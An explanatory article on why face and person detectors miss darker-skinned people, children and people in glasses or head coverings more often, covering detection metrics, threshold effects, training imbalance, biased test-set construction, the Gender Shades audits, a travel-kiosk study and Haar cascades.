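# Why face and person detectors miss some groups more than others

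## How a detector finds a face or a person, and how its misses are counted

Face and person detectors find each face or person in an image and mark it with a box. Phone cameras, passport gates, exam software and driver-assistance systems use them, usually as the first of several steps. Some detectors miss people with darker skin, children, or people in head coverings more often than they miss everyone else. This happens partly because of how developers build and train a detector and partly because of how testers score it. A detector can score very well overall while often missing people in one group.

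A detector outputs only the positions of faces or people. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection from face recognition, which identifies a person by comparing their face with a database of known ones, and from face classification, which labels a face by sex or age band, for example.

Both of those tasks start from the detector's output, though, so a miss affects them too. If a passport gate's detector returns no box, the gate has no face to compare with the passport photo, however good its comparison software is. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes the same dependence in programs that trace a person's outline inside a detected box, which never attempt the outline if the box is missing. A driving system that plans from camera boxes alone can't respond to a pedestrian the detector missed. Disputes over police face matching mostly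 concern a different error, the false match, in which a program pairs photos of two different people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to such errors by March 2026. A false match produces a name that somebody can contest, while a missed face often leaves no record.

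### From image to box

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Older detectors slid a small window across the grid and classified each position as face or not face. Haar cascades, the best-known kind, did this by comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Most current detectors are neural networks that directly predict the coordinates of a box around each face or person.

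Birchfield sorts these networks into two families. Two-stage detectors first propose a modest number of regions that probably contain something, then classify each region and adjust its edges. Single-stage detectors, such as the YOLO series, divide the image into a coarse grid and predict a fixed number of boxes for each cell in a single pass. Each box has a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1.

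*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes how most models output a large number of candidate boxes, far too many to use, and then cut the list down twice. Several candidates usually sit on the same face, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily. The program then discards every remaining box that scores below a set number, called the confidence threshold, and reports the rest.

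Birchfield gives the example of a photo of two cats and two remote controls. At a threshold of 0.7, a standard two-stage detector reports exactly those four objects, each with a score above 0.78. Lowering the threshold reveals more boxes that the network had already produced, including a "couch" and a "bed" that both cover most of the picture and score around 0.54.

A detector can miss a face for several reasons. The network may produce no box near it. Non-maximum suppression may delete its box because it overlaps a higher-scoring box on a person in front. Or the box may score below the threshold. The user sees no box in any of these cases, but lowering the threshold only recovers faces whose boxes scored too low.

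### Hits, misses and average precision

To score a detector, testers need images on which people have already drawn the true boxes. A predicted box almost never coincides with the true one pixel for pixel, so the test needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual rule is intersection over union:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area the two boxes cover together

Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The face counts as found if the required IoU is 0.5, but as missed if it is 0.75.

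Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, lay out the standard counting procedure. Testers run the detector over the test set, keep the boxes that score above a confidence threshold, and compare them with the true boxes. A reported box that overlaps a true box by more than the required IoU is a true positive (TP). Any other reported box is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A true box left without a match is a false negative (FN), which is to say a miss. From these counts:

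recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are right. Both change with the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Average precision, or AP, compresses that whole trade-off into one number. The tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step, plots precision p against recall r, and takes the area under the curve:

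AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

For example, a detector might be tested on four faces and return four boxes which, from highest score to lowest, are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. It misses the fourth face. Each hit adds 0.25 to recall, and precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed face adds nothing, so average precision (AP) is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69.

The number after AP is the required IoU in percent, so AP50 requires an overlap of 0.5 and AP75 requires 0.75. Many benchmarks average over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. The box 20 pixels out of place counts as a hit under AP50 but as both a miss and a false alarm under AP75. A group can therefore score worse on AP75 because its boxes fit loosely, even when the detector locates everyone in it.

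AP has a second peculiarity that matters more for comparing groups. Two groups can have equal AP even when a product is much more likely to detect one than the other. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents, points out that AP requires no choice of threshold, because it depends only on how the scores rank the boxes. If we subtract 0.2 from every score in one group's images, for right and wrong boxes alike, the ranking and AP stay the same, but a product with its threshold fixed at 0.5 now misses every face that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7.

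Precision is also hard to calculate by group. A false detection such as a box around a lamp post belongs to no group, so a tester who wants precision for darker-skinned people has to invent a rule for assigning such boxes. Recall needs no such rule, because it is the share of the group's faces that the detector found. Moussi and colleagues compare groups by recall for face detection, and *RESFL* (2025) does so for person detection, with the IoU and confidence thresholds fixed in advance so that each hit and miss is unambiguous.

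### What an average hides

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 faces, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The detector finds 98% of group A (882 faces) and 80% of group B (80 faces). Its overall recall is 962 out of 1,000, or 96.2%, which most readers of a product sheet would consider good, even though the detector misses 20% of group B.

The gap in recall is 18 percentage points. The comparison looks worse in miss rates, which are 2% for group A and 20% for group B, so a member of group B is ten times as likely to go undetected. Group B makes up a tenth of the test set but accounts for 20 of the 38 misses.

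The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average, which Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write out for prediction errors in general:

overall error = Σ (share of group g in the population × error on group g)

Because group B has a weight of only 0.1, it has little effect on overall recall. If the detector found only half of group B, overall recall would still be 93.2%, and if it found nobody in group B, 88.2%. A company could also raise overall recall by about two points by finding everyone in group A, without finding any more faces from group B.

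The choice of summary statistic also changes how serious the gap looks. *RESFL* divides the worst group's recall by the best group's, which here gives a tolerable-sounding 0.82. Moussi and colleagues report a "disparity", the standard deviation of recall across groups, which for these two groups is 9 points, half the gap. All of these numbers (18 points, a factor of ten, 0.82, 9 points) describe the same 38 missed faces. The factor of ten is the closest to what a member of group B experiences, but it is also the least stable. When the better-served group's miss rate is near zero, a few more or fewer missed faces in that group can double the factor.

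Recall measured on a small group also has more sampling error. If group B has 100 faces, a measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall from the low seventies to the high eighties.

### One threshold, two groups

The 98% and 80% figures apply at only one threshold. Suppose group B's faces tend to score lower than group A's, so more of group B's scores are close to the threshold. The invented figures below use the same 1,000 faces.

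| Confidence threshold | Recall, group A | Recall, group B | Gap in recall | Ratio of miss rates | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 92% | 58% | 34 points | 5 | 15 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 80% | 18 points | 10 | 60 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 99.3% | 92% | 7 points | 12 | 400 | 71% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 6 points of recall for group A and 22 for group B. Lowering it again to 0.3 finds another 24 faces, half of them from group B, but also adds 340 false alarms, or about 14 for every face gained. At each step the gap in recall shrinks while the ratio of miss rates grows, so correct calculations can show the detector becoming either fairer or less fair, depending on which measure is reported.

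In real detectors, a very low threshold can produce many more false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) counted boxes at a threshold of 0.05. One detector found 97% of the apples but produced 5,061 false alarms, for a precision of 22%. Another found about 96% of the apples with 745 false alarms. The same threshold is evidently not equally strict in every detector, so copying it from one product to another doesn't guarantee the same miss rate.

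In face recognition, it is well documented that scores can be shifted for one group relative to another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the US standards institute's running evaluation of face-matching programs, traces differences in false matches to higher similarity scores for some groups, which can happen when developers had too few images of those groups to train on. Detection scores measure something different from matching scores, but a single threshold works the same way for both. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that spot faked videos, used one threshold for everyone and found that the differences between groups depended on where it was set.

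The usual way of choosing a threshold doesn't protect a small group either. Developers commonly try several values on a set of validation images and keep the one with the best combined score. *RipBench* does this with a score that weights recall above precision. If nine in ten validation faces belong to group A, the choice depends mostly on how well the detector does on group A. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports, from a review of detectors for road scenes, that thresholds tuned on familiar data don't guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change.

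Setting a separate threshold for each group is close to useless as a fix for a detector's uneven misses, because the program would have to identify a face's group before it had found the face. Even in recognition, where the group might be on file, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that scoring each group at its own best threshold gives overly optimistic results on fairness.

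### Why a small group can fare worse in training

When a detector scores differently on different groups, training is the first place to look for the cause. Developers train a detector on images with true boxes. They compute a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the truth, average it over all the training examples, and adjust the network's parameters to lower the average. A group with few examples can end up with worse detection in two distinct ways. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) complain in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that industry and researchers often call both "biased data" without distinguishing them.

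One is uncertainty. What a network learns from 100 faces depends heavily on which 100 faces the developers happened to collect; with another 100 it would have come out differently. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, make this precise by splitting a group's expected error into three parts:

error on a group = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the part of the error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training sample, and it tends to be larger for the group with fewer examples. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that remains because the type of model cannot fit the group well. Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the information available. An underexposed photo of a dark face is a plausible case of noise. If the camera recorded almost no detail, training on more photos like it will not help, and the remedy is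 better lighting or a better sensor.

Rolf and colleagues turn the effect of sample size into a formula. With n(g) examples from group g and n examples in all,

error on group g ≈ a ÷ n(g)^p + b ÷ n^q + c

where a, b and c are constants for the group and p and q set how fast more data helps. If p is one half, a group with a ninth of the examples has a first term three times as large. The second term falls with everybody's data, because much of what makes a face a face is common to all groups. This is why leaving a group out of the training set does not have to ruin detection for it. The constant c is the floor that remains however much data the developers gather.

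The other way is weight. With 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, the quantity that training reduces is

average loss = 0.9 × loss on A + 0.1 × loss on B

Suppose an adjustment to the network would lower the loss on A by 0.02 and raise the loss on B by 0.15. The weighted average would change by 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.15 = −0.003, so the adjustment would count as an improvement, even though it harms a member of group B more than seven times as much as it helps a member of group A. With equal weights, the same adjustment would raise the average by 0.065.

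Collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove this second effect. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves a version of it for programs that answer yes or no. Under stated conditions, unequal group sizes alone create a gap between the groups, which grows at least in proportion to how far the larger group's share exceeds one half, even if each group's own data stays the same. The conditions require the same measurements to point to "yes" more strongly in the small group than in the large one, as when a low-contrast patch is usually a face in the small group's photos and usually background in the large group's. If a patch means the same thing in both groups, training involves no conflict that could be resolved in the larger group's favour.

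Adding examples from the small group reduces both its low weight in training and the uncertainty that comes from having few examples. Reweighting, in which the developer multiplies the loss on the small group's examples, addresses only the weight and can make the uncertainty worse. Wilson and colleagues tried it on pedestrian detectors. Rolf and colleagues show that when a group is severely underrepresented, the multiplier becomes large, so the quirks of a few examples can strongly influence the model. In their experiments, which cover prediction tasks in general, reweighting could help, but the make-up of the training set most consistently determined how well each group fared.

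Counting training examples doesn't show what a detector learns from them. A proxy feature is a cue that usually accompanies a face or person in the training data and that the detector comes to rely on. Examples may include contrast between the eyes and cheeks for faces, and adult height for pedestrians. A detector can learn such a cue without anyone intending it, because training reinforces anything that lowers the loss. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reviews evidence that networks rely on simple cues even when the same images contain more informative but more complicated ones.

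A shortcut is a related but stricter idea. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a definition in which a shortcut cue adds information during training but none once the program is in use. Proxy features usually remain informative in use. Adult height, for example, is a good sign of a pedestrian on real streets because most pedestrians are adults. But a detector that relies on it is more likely to miss children, and because children are a minority in most test sets, those misses barely affect the average. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern across machine learning, with high average accuracy alongside unacceptable results for particular subgroups.

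### Who counts as which group

Every gap depends on somebody having sorted the people in the images, and the ways of sorting are not interchangeable.

Many audits use the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale from 1975 that uses six skin types to predict how readily skin burns in ultraviolet light. Auditors often reduce it to two groups, lighter (types 1 to 3) and darker (types 4 to 6), which separates the neighbouring types 3 and 4 but groups type 4 with type 6. Annotators can't see from a photo how readily someone burns, so they judge the skin colour on their screen. When Wilson and colleagues began labelling pedestrians from street scenes, even a single annotator gave the same picture different labels on different occasions, largely because many of the cropped figures were tiny.

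An instrument can measure skin lightness, written L*, directly from the skin, so no annotator has to judge it. The scale runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), so a lower value means darker skin. Because the person must be present, the method works for volunteers at a test site but not for photos collected from the web.

Audits that use web photos must rely on perceived labels, meaning an annotator's judgement of a person's skin tone, sex, age or ethnicity from the picture alone. Moussi and colleagues chose perceived ethnicity over skin tone because lighting changes apparent skin tone so much; their dataset has two photos of Barack Obama in which his skin looks markedly different. If annotators label dimly lit faces as darker, the "darker" group will contain more dim photos, and its lower recall will be partly due to the lighting. Ethnicity labels also have problems. The Federation of American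 Scientists notes that the usual categories contain many people of mixed race, that Black Americans may differ in their mix of traits from East Africans, and that nobody yet knows which aspects of appearance cause the differences in face recognition.

Annotators also see faces they cannot assign to a group. Moussi and colleagues first removed images with extremely small, blurred or hidden faces, then removed any image with a face annotators could not assign, so that no group would show worse results merely because its images were harder. The choice is defensible, but faces that are hard for a person to label are often hard for a detector to find, so an audit that drops them measures the gap only on easier images.

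## Gender Shades and the make-up of face test sets

A test set can reveal a gap between groups only if it contains enough people from each. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) counted the people from each group in two well-known face benchmarks, built a more balanced set, and used it to test three commercial products.

The products were sex classifiers, so the audit's error rates measure the share of faces labelled wrongly, not the share missed. A product could find every face and have a high error rate. The audit still matters for detectors, because an unbalanced test set hides a gap in recall just as it hides one in classification.

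### Who was in the benchmarks

IJB-A is a US government benchmark from 2015 with photos and videos of 500 public figures. Adience, from 2014, has photos of 2,284 people from personal albums on the photo-sharing site Flickr. One of the two researchers assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type from a single image, leaving out 90 people in Adience whose photos were too unclear. Lighter-skinned people (types 1 to 3) made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. The table also splits each set by sex and includes the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which Buolamwini and Gebru built afterwards.

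| Test set | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The 4.4% in IJB-A is 22 women, so one more error among them would raise the group's error rate by 4.5 points. Adience has slightly more women than men, but its skin types are still unbalanced.

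The new set consists of official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru picked parliaments with many women, in countries where most people's skin types fall at one end or the other of the scale. As a result, few members were near the awkward boundary between types 3 and 4. Three annotators labelled every portrait, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types.

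### What the classifiers got wrong

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

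Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people overall, but 34.5% on the women and 0.7% on the men.

The paper's tables define the error rate as one minus positive predictive value, which is the same as one minus precision. But the overall figures add up only if each rate is the share of that group's faces given the wrong label. Buolamwini (2017) tabulates the rates this way in *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper.

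### Skin or photograph?

The darker and lighter faces mostly came from different photographers. About 97% of the darker-skinned members sat in the African parliaments, and 87% of the lighter-skinned members sat in the Nordic ones. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, while those from Rwanda and Senegal varied most in pose and lighting. Some of the gap in results between skin types could therefore have come from differences between the photos.

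Buolamwini and Gebru answered by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were the most consistent in pose and lighting. The set included 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members of its parliament. Error rates on darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. No other group had an error rate above 5.7%, and none of the three products made any errors on lighter-skinned women. With only 27 lighter-skinned women in the sample, their true error rate could have been as high as about 11%, which is still less than half the lowest rate for darker-skinned women.

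This is a good reply to the part of the objection about image source, but a weaker one to the part about exposure. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings often suit lighter skin better. Even when two people are photographed in the same room, one can come out better lit than the other.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated the cause more directly in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They worked at IBM, one of the audited companies. They changed only the skin colour in face photos and checked whether the classifier changed its answer. It mostly didn't, and they concluded that skin type was not the cause. They also ruled out hair length by cropping out the hair. Lip and eye make-up, however, strongly predicted the label "female". *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) summarises their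 explanation as differences in the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks, together with cosmetics.

*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) notes that the experiment used an open-source classifier, so it can't settle why the commercial classifiers failed. Darkening the skin in a well-exposed photo also doesn't reproduce what happens when a camera records too little detail.

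The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training data. In that case, skin colour would predict the errors without causing them. There is no particular reason to expect make-up, at least, to explain a detector's misses, since it is a cue for telling women from men.

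### The same portraits a year later

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, and by between 5.7 and 8.3 points overall. The gap between the worst-served and best-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Results for lighter-skinned men barely improved because their error rates were already very low, but no company had narrowed its gap by making results worse for the group it already served well.

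The classifiers improved on the same portraits, so the images must already have contained most of the information needed to classify these women correctly, at least for Microsoft and Face++. Little of those two companies' 2017 error can have been what Chen and colleagues call noise, the error that no model could avoid.

It is much weaker evidence of which change caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both stressed training data in their public statements, and more varied data is a plausible explanation. But none of the companies disclosed exactly what data it had added or what else it had changed. They may also have tuned their products to this kind of test. The researchers had not shared the image set, but the 2018 paper described it well enough for a company to rebuild it.

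The follow-up also cannot show how much public criticism contributed to the named companies' improvement. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, and found error rates on darker-skinned women of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. These rates look similar to the named companies' results from 2017. But Amazon and Kairos were each measured only once, so we can't tell whether they had been improving too.

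IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the faces its classifier labelled with more than 99% confidence, which removed most of the errors from the calculation. The audit used whichever label scored higher.

### Faces that a detector keeps out of the test

A similar problem can arise while a test set is being built. To collect thousands of face photos cheaply, researchers often run an existing detector over a large pile of images and keep what it finds, so any face it misses never enters the set.

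Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, is the best-known example. For years it was a standard test of face recognition, with 13,233 images of 5,749 people. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the report that introduced it, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues describe running the Viola-Jones detector, a Haar cascade, on news photos. A person then deleted the false alarms, the duplicates and the faces nobody could name, but no one went back to add faces the detector had missed.

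Huang and colleagues deliberately limited the set to faces that a detector had found, because they wanted researchers to work on the kind of face crops that a real system would pass along. They warned that the set had few side views and few faces seen from above or below. This choice is reasonable for testing recognition on that detector's output, but it becomes a problem when people treat the scores as evidence about faces in general.

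The set is also an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% White. The detector's effect on this imbalance is unknown because there is no count of the faces it missed. The news photos probably account for much of the imbalance.

Adience has a similar history, although the paper that introduced it is titled *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces*. Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner used "unfiltered" to mean that the owners of the photos had not removed the bad ones. The researchers themselves ran Viola-Jones on every photo, rotating the photo in five-degree steps to catch tilted heads. They then discarded any face that was turned more than 45 degrees from the camera or whose features a second program couldn't locate. Buolamwini suspected that detection failures had kept some darker-skinned people out of Adience, though she thought the make-up of Flickr's users could also explain why it included so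 few.

A hypothetical example shows how this filtering affects the measured gap between groups. A photo collection contains 1,000 faces from each of two groups, A and B. An old detector finds 950 faces from group A and 700 from group B, and those become the test set. A developer then scores a new detector on this set. The new detector is better but tends to miss the same difficult faces.

| | Group A | Group B |
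|---|---|---|
| Faces in the original photos | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faces the new detector misses | 30 | 150 |
| True miss rate | 3% | 15% |
| Faces the old detector found | 950 | 700 |
| Of these, faces the new detector misses | 6 | 15 |
| Miss rate on the test set | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The true gap in miss rate is 12 points, and the test set shows 1.5. Of the 150 group B faces that the new detector misses, 135 are absent from the test because the old detector missed them too. In general,

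measured miss rate = (new detector's misses − misses shared with the old detector) ÷ faces the old detector found

The harm depends on how much the two detectors miss the same faces. If the new detector's misses were unrelated to the old one's, both miss rates would be accurate, and the only harm would be fewer group B faces in the test set. The old detector would have perfect recall for both groups if the developer scored it, with the same settings, on the set it was used to build.

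Balancing the test set afterwards does not help. If a developer added 250 more group B faces found by the old detector, so that each group had 950, the measured gap would still be about 1.5 points.

### How IJB-A avoided the filter

Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, built IJB-A to avoid this problem by selecting faces without a detector. They chose people by name, aiming for a wide geographic spread, and searched the web for photos and videos of them. At least five paid online workers then drew boxes around all the faces in each image or video frame, and analysts corrected the mistakes.

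Klare and colleagues ran Viola-Jones on the finished set. It found 37.0% of the faces at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per ten images, and 17.3% at one per hundred. A government detector that had done best in a recent comparison found 76.5% and 25.9% at the same false alarm rates. If they had used Viola-Jones at the looser setting to choose the faces, the set would have lacked nearly two-thirds of them.

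Klare and colleagues removed faces smaller than 36 pixels from IJB-A, so it can't be used to test how well a detector finds people in the distance. Drawing the boxes by hand also didn't change who was in the photos. Of the 500 people, 284 came from Europe or North America and 41 from Africa, and public figures are mostly men. As a result, the set included 22 darker-skinned women, even though it was designed for geographic variety. A more expensive remedy is to recruit people for the purpose and photograph them with their consent, as the makers of the later test set FHIBE did.

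### Misses inside the Gender Shades audit

A detector can also affect which faces are scored, if testers leave out those for which a product returned no result. The follow-up audit did this, and a later study of travel kiosks excluded all of one system's images. Buolamwini's thesis also reports error rates for detected faces without listing the undetected ones.

The Gender Shades thesis reports that Face++ was 80.95% accurate on the 75 Rwandan members of parliament. No whole number of correct answers out of 75 gives that figure, but 51 out of 63 does, and the separate rates for women and men also imply 63 faces. Face++ therefore returned no label for 12 Rwandans, presumably because it found no face in their photos.

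The same calculation for the 224 members from Rwanda and Senegal gives 32 missing results for Face++ (14%), 21 for Microsoft (9%) and 7 for IBM (3%). Among the 546 Swedish and Finnish members, Face++ had one missing result and the other two products had none.

This looks like a serious gap in miss rate, though the audit was not measuring detection. Pose and lighting may explain part of the gap because they varied most in the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal, so the South African check matters here as well. By the thesis's labels, which differ slightly from the paper's, South Africa had 349 darker-skinned and 88 lighter-skinned members. Face++ returned nothing for 6 darker-skinned members and 1 lighter-skinned member, and Microsoft for 3 darker-skinned members and no lighter-skinned ones. IBM returned nothing for 9 darker-skinned members (about 3%) and 8 lighter-skinned ones (about 9%).

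These counts are small, and a failed upload could explain some of them. Still, among the South African faces, the classification gap was as large as in the whole set, while the detection gap almost disappeared for two products and reversed for the third. The photographs may explain most of the missing Rwandan and Senegalese faces better than skin type does.

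## Travel kiosks that failed to find darker faces

The number of faces missing from the Gender Shades results has to be worked out from its accuracy figures. For *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) counted failures directly by having 624 volunteers use two kiosks designed to photograph travellers' faces. One kiosk failed to get a usable image of 2 people, and the other failed with 44. The second kiosk failed most often with people who had darker skin, glasses or a head covering, and the researchers traced much of the problem to a type of face detector published in 2001.

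### Testing whole kiosks on volunteers

Most tests of face software are technology tests, which use a fixed collection of stored images. They are good for comparing algorithms but leave out the camera, the lighting and the instructions to the user. An operational test observes a system at work on real travellers, though privacy law often limits what testers can learn about them. Cook and colleagues ran a scenario test, in which recruited volunteers use the complete system in a simulation of its intended setting. The testers control the conditions and can record traits such as each volunteer's age and skin lightness.

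A laboratory in Maryland did the work with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The paper calls the two kiosks System A and System B and doesn't name their makers. Both were already in limited use. System A guided people automatically, while System B had an operator who started each capture but didn't answer questions. Everyone used System A first, so any benefit from practice should have gone to System B.

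Volunteers reported their age, sex, height and race. Staff measured skin lightness (L*) on both temples with a colour meter and averaged the two readings. Two reviewers then noted who had worn glasses or a head covering at each kiosk. At System B, 195 people wore glasses and 79 had their heads covered. (The paper's table of these counts has its "yes" and "no" columns reversed, since its failure rates fit only these numbers.)

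A failure to acquire means that the kiosk captured no image or captured one that failed its built-in quality check. System A's failure rate was 0.32% and System B's was 7.05%. System A acquired 43 of the 44 people System B failed to acquire, and System B acquired one person System A failed to acquire. If the kiosks were equally good, a split of 43 to 1 would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. At an airport, staff have to check the traveller's identity by hand after each failure.

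### Who System B failed to acquire

The table shows the groups with the lowest and highest failure rates for each factor.

| Factor | Lowest failure rate, System B | Highest failure rate, System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness | 0% (L* 53.7 to 55.2) | 17.7% (L* 21.1 to 33.4) |
| Head covering | 4.6% (without) | 24.1% (with) |
| Glasses | 3.3% (without) | 15.4% (with) |
| Age | 4.4% (31 to 45) | 11.3% (61 and over) |
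| Race | 4.0% (White) | 9.4% (Black) |
| Sex | 4.8% (women) | 9.6% (men) |
| Height | 5.7% (up to 163 cm) | 9.2% (over 178 cm) |

These factors overlap. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, for example, and men tend to be taller. To separate the effects, Cook and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of failure, p, from several factors at once:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × factor 1 + β₂ × factor 2 + …

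The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. Each coefficient β is how much a factor raises or lowers it when the other factors stay the same. Glasses and head coverings are coded as 0 or 1. Lightness, age and height are measured in standard deviations from the volunteers' average.

Adding factors always makes a model fit its own data at least slightly better, even if the factors are irrelevant. The researchers therefore chose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

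BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L̂)

Here k is the number of coefficients, n is the number of people, and L̂ measures how well the model fits. With about 624 people, every extra coefficient has to improve the last term by more than 6.4 to be worth including. Of the seven factors in the table, four survived:

log odds of failure = −4.23 − 0.63 × lightness + 1.90 × head covering + 1.92 × glasses + 0.52 × age

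The predicted failure rate is 1.43% for a volunteer of average lightness and age with no glasses or head covering. Changing only skin lightness raises it to 8.03% for the darkest-skinned volunteer, who was 2.87 standard deviations below average, and lowers it to 0.45% for the lightest-skinned. Glasses alone raise the rate from 1.43% to 9.04%, and a head covering alone raises it to 8.89%. Changing only age gives a rate of 0.53% for the youngest volunteer and 4.40% for the oldest.

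The 8.03% applies to someone without glasses or a head covering. The same coefficients give a predicted failure rate of about 38% for a person with the darkest skin who wears glasses, against 3% for a person with the lightest skin who wears them. This helps explain why the raw failure rate in the darkest band was as high as 17.7%. The 38% is less reliable, however, because it assumes that the effects of skin tone and glasses add up on the log-odds scale, and the researchers did not test whether they do.

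The final model did not include self-reported race, although Black volunteers failed more than twice as often as White ones. Once the model included skin lightness, adding race did not improve its predictions enough to justify the extra coefficients. This suggests that the disparity comes more from how the camera and detector handle dark skin than from other features that vary between the racial groups. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect of race. With only 44 failures, the test had limited power to detect one, and race faced twice the penalty of a single-coefficient variable because its three categories required two coefficients.

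Sex also dropped out of the statistical model, even though the kiosks failed twice as often for men as for women. This may be partly because women generally have lighter skin, according to a review of research on differences between male and female faces in *Sexual Dimorphism*.

The model is useful for comparing groups but can't identify which individuals System B will fail to acquire. When a volunteer the system failed to acquire is paired with one it acquired, the model assigns the first a higher risk 84% of the time. But its average predicted risk was only 19 percentage points higher for the volunteers the system failed to acquire than for the rest.

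### How a Haar cascade rejects a window

System B looked for faces with two Haar cascades, one for faces seen from the front and one for eyes. Both came from OpenCV, a free image-processing library whose Python version developers download over half a million times a day. Viola and Jones (2001) introduced the method in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. They built it for speed, and it could process 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

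The cascade uses brightness alone, so it works on a grey image. It examines one small window at a time, 24 by 24 pixels in the original version, and compares neighbouring rectangles inside it:

feature value = total brightness of one rectangle − total brightness of the rectangle next to it

Some features combine three or four rectangles. There are more than 180,000 ways to place the rectangles in one window, far too many to check, so a training program selects the useful ones. It first finds the feature and cut-off that best separate example faces from background. It then gives more weight to the examples that this feature got wrong, finds the best feature for the reweighted examples, and repeats. Even the early features were wrong 10% to 30% of the time on their own, so the detector combines many of them in a weighted vote.

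The first feature the program selected compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, because the eye region is usually darker. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

Nearly all the windows in a photo contain no face, so the detector saves time by discarding most of them early. Viola and Jones arranged 6,061 features into 38 stages, with one in the first stage, ten in the second, and more in later ones. A window must pass every stage to count as a face, and the detector drops it permanently the first time it fails. On average, the detector computed ten features per window.

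This design can turn a small disadvantage at each stage into a large one overall, because the pass rates multiply:

recall ≈ share passing stage 1 × share passing stage 2 × … × share passing stage 38

Suppose each stage passes 99.9% of the group A faces that reach it and 99% of the group B faces. Recall is then about 96% for group A and 68% for group B, so a difference of less than one point per stage produces a 28-point gap in recall.

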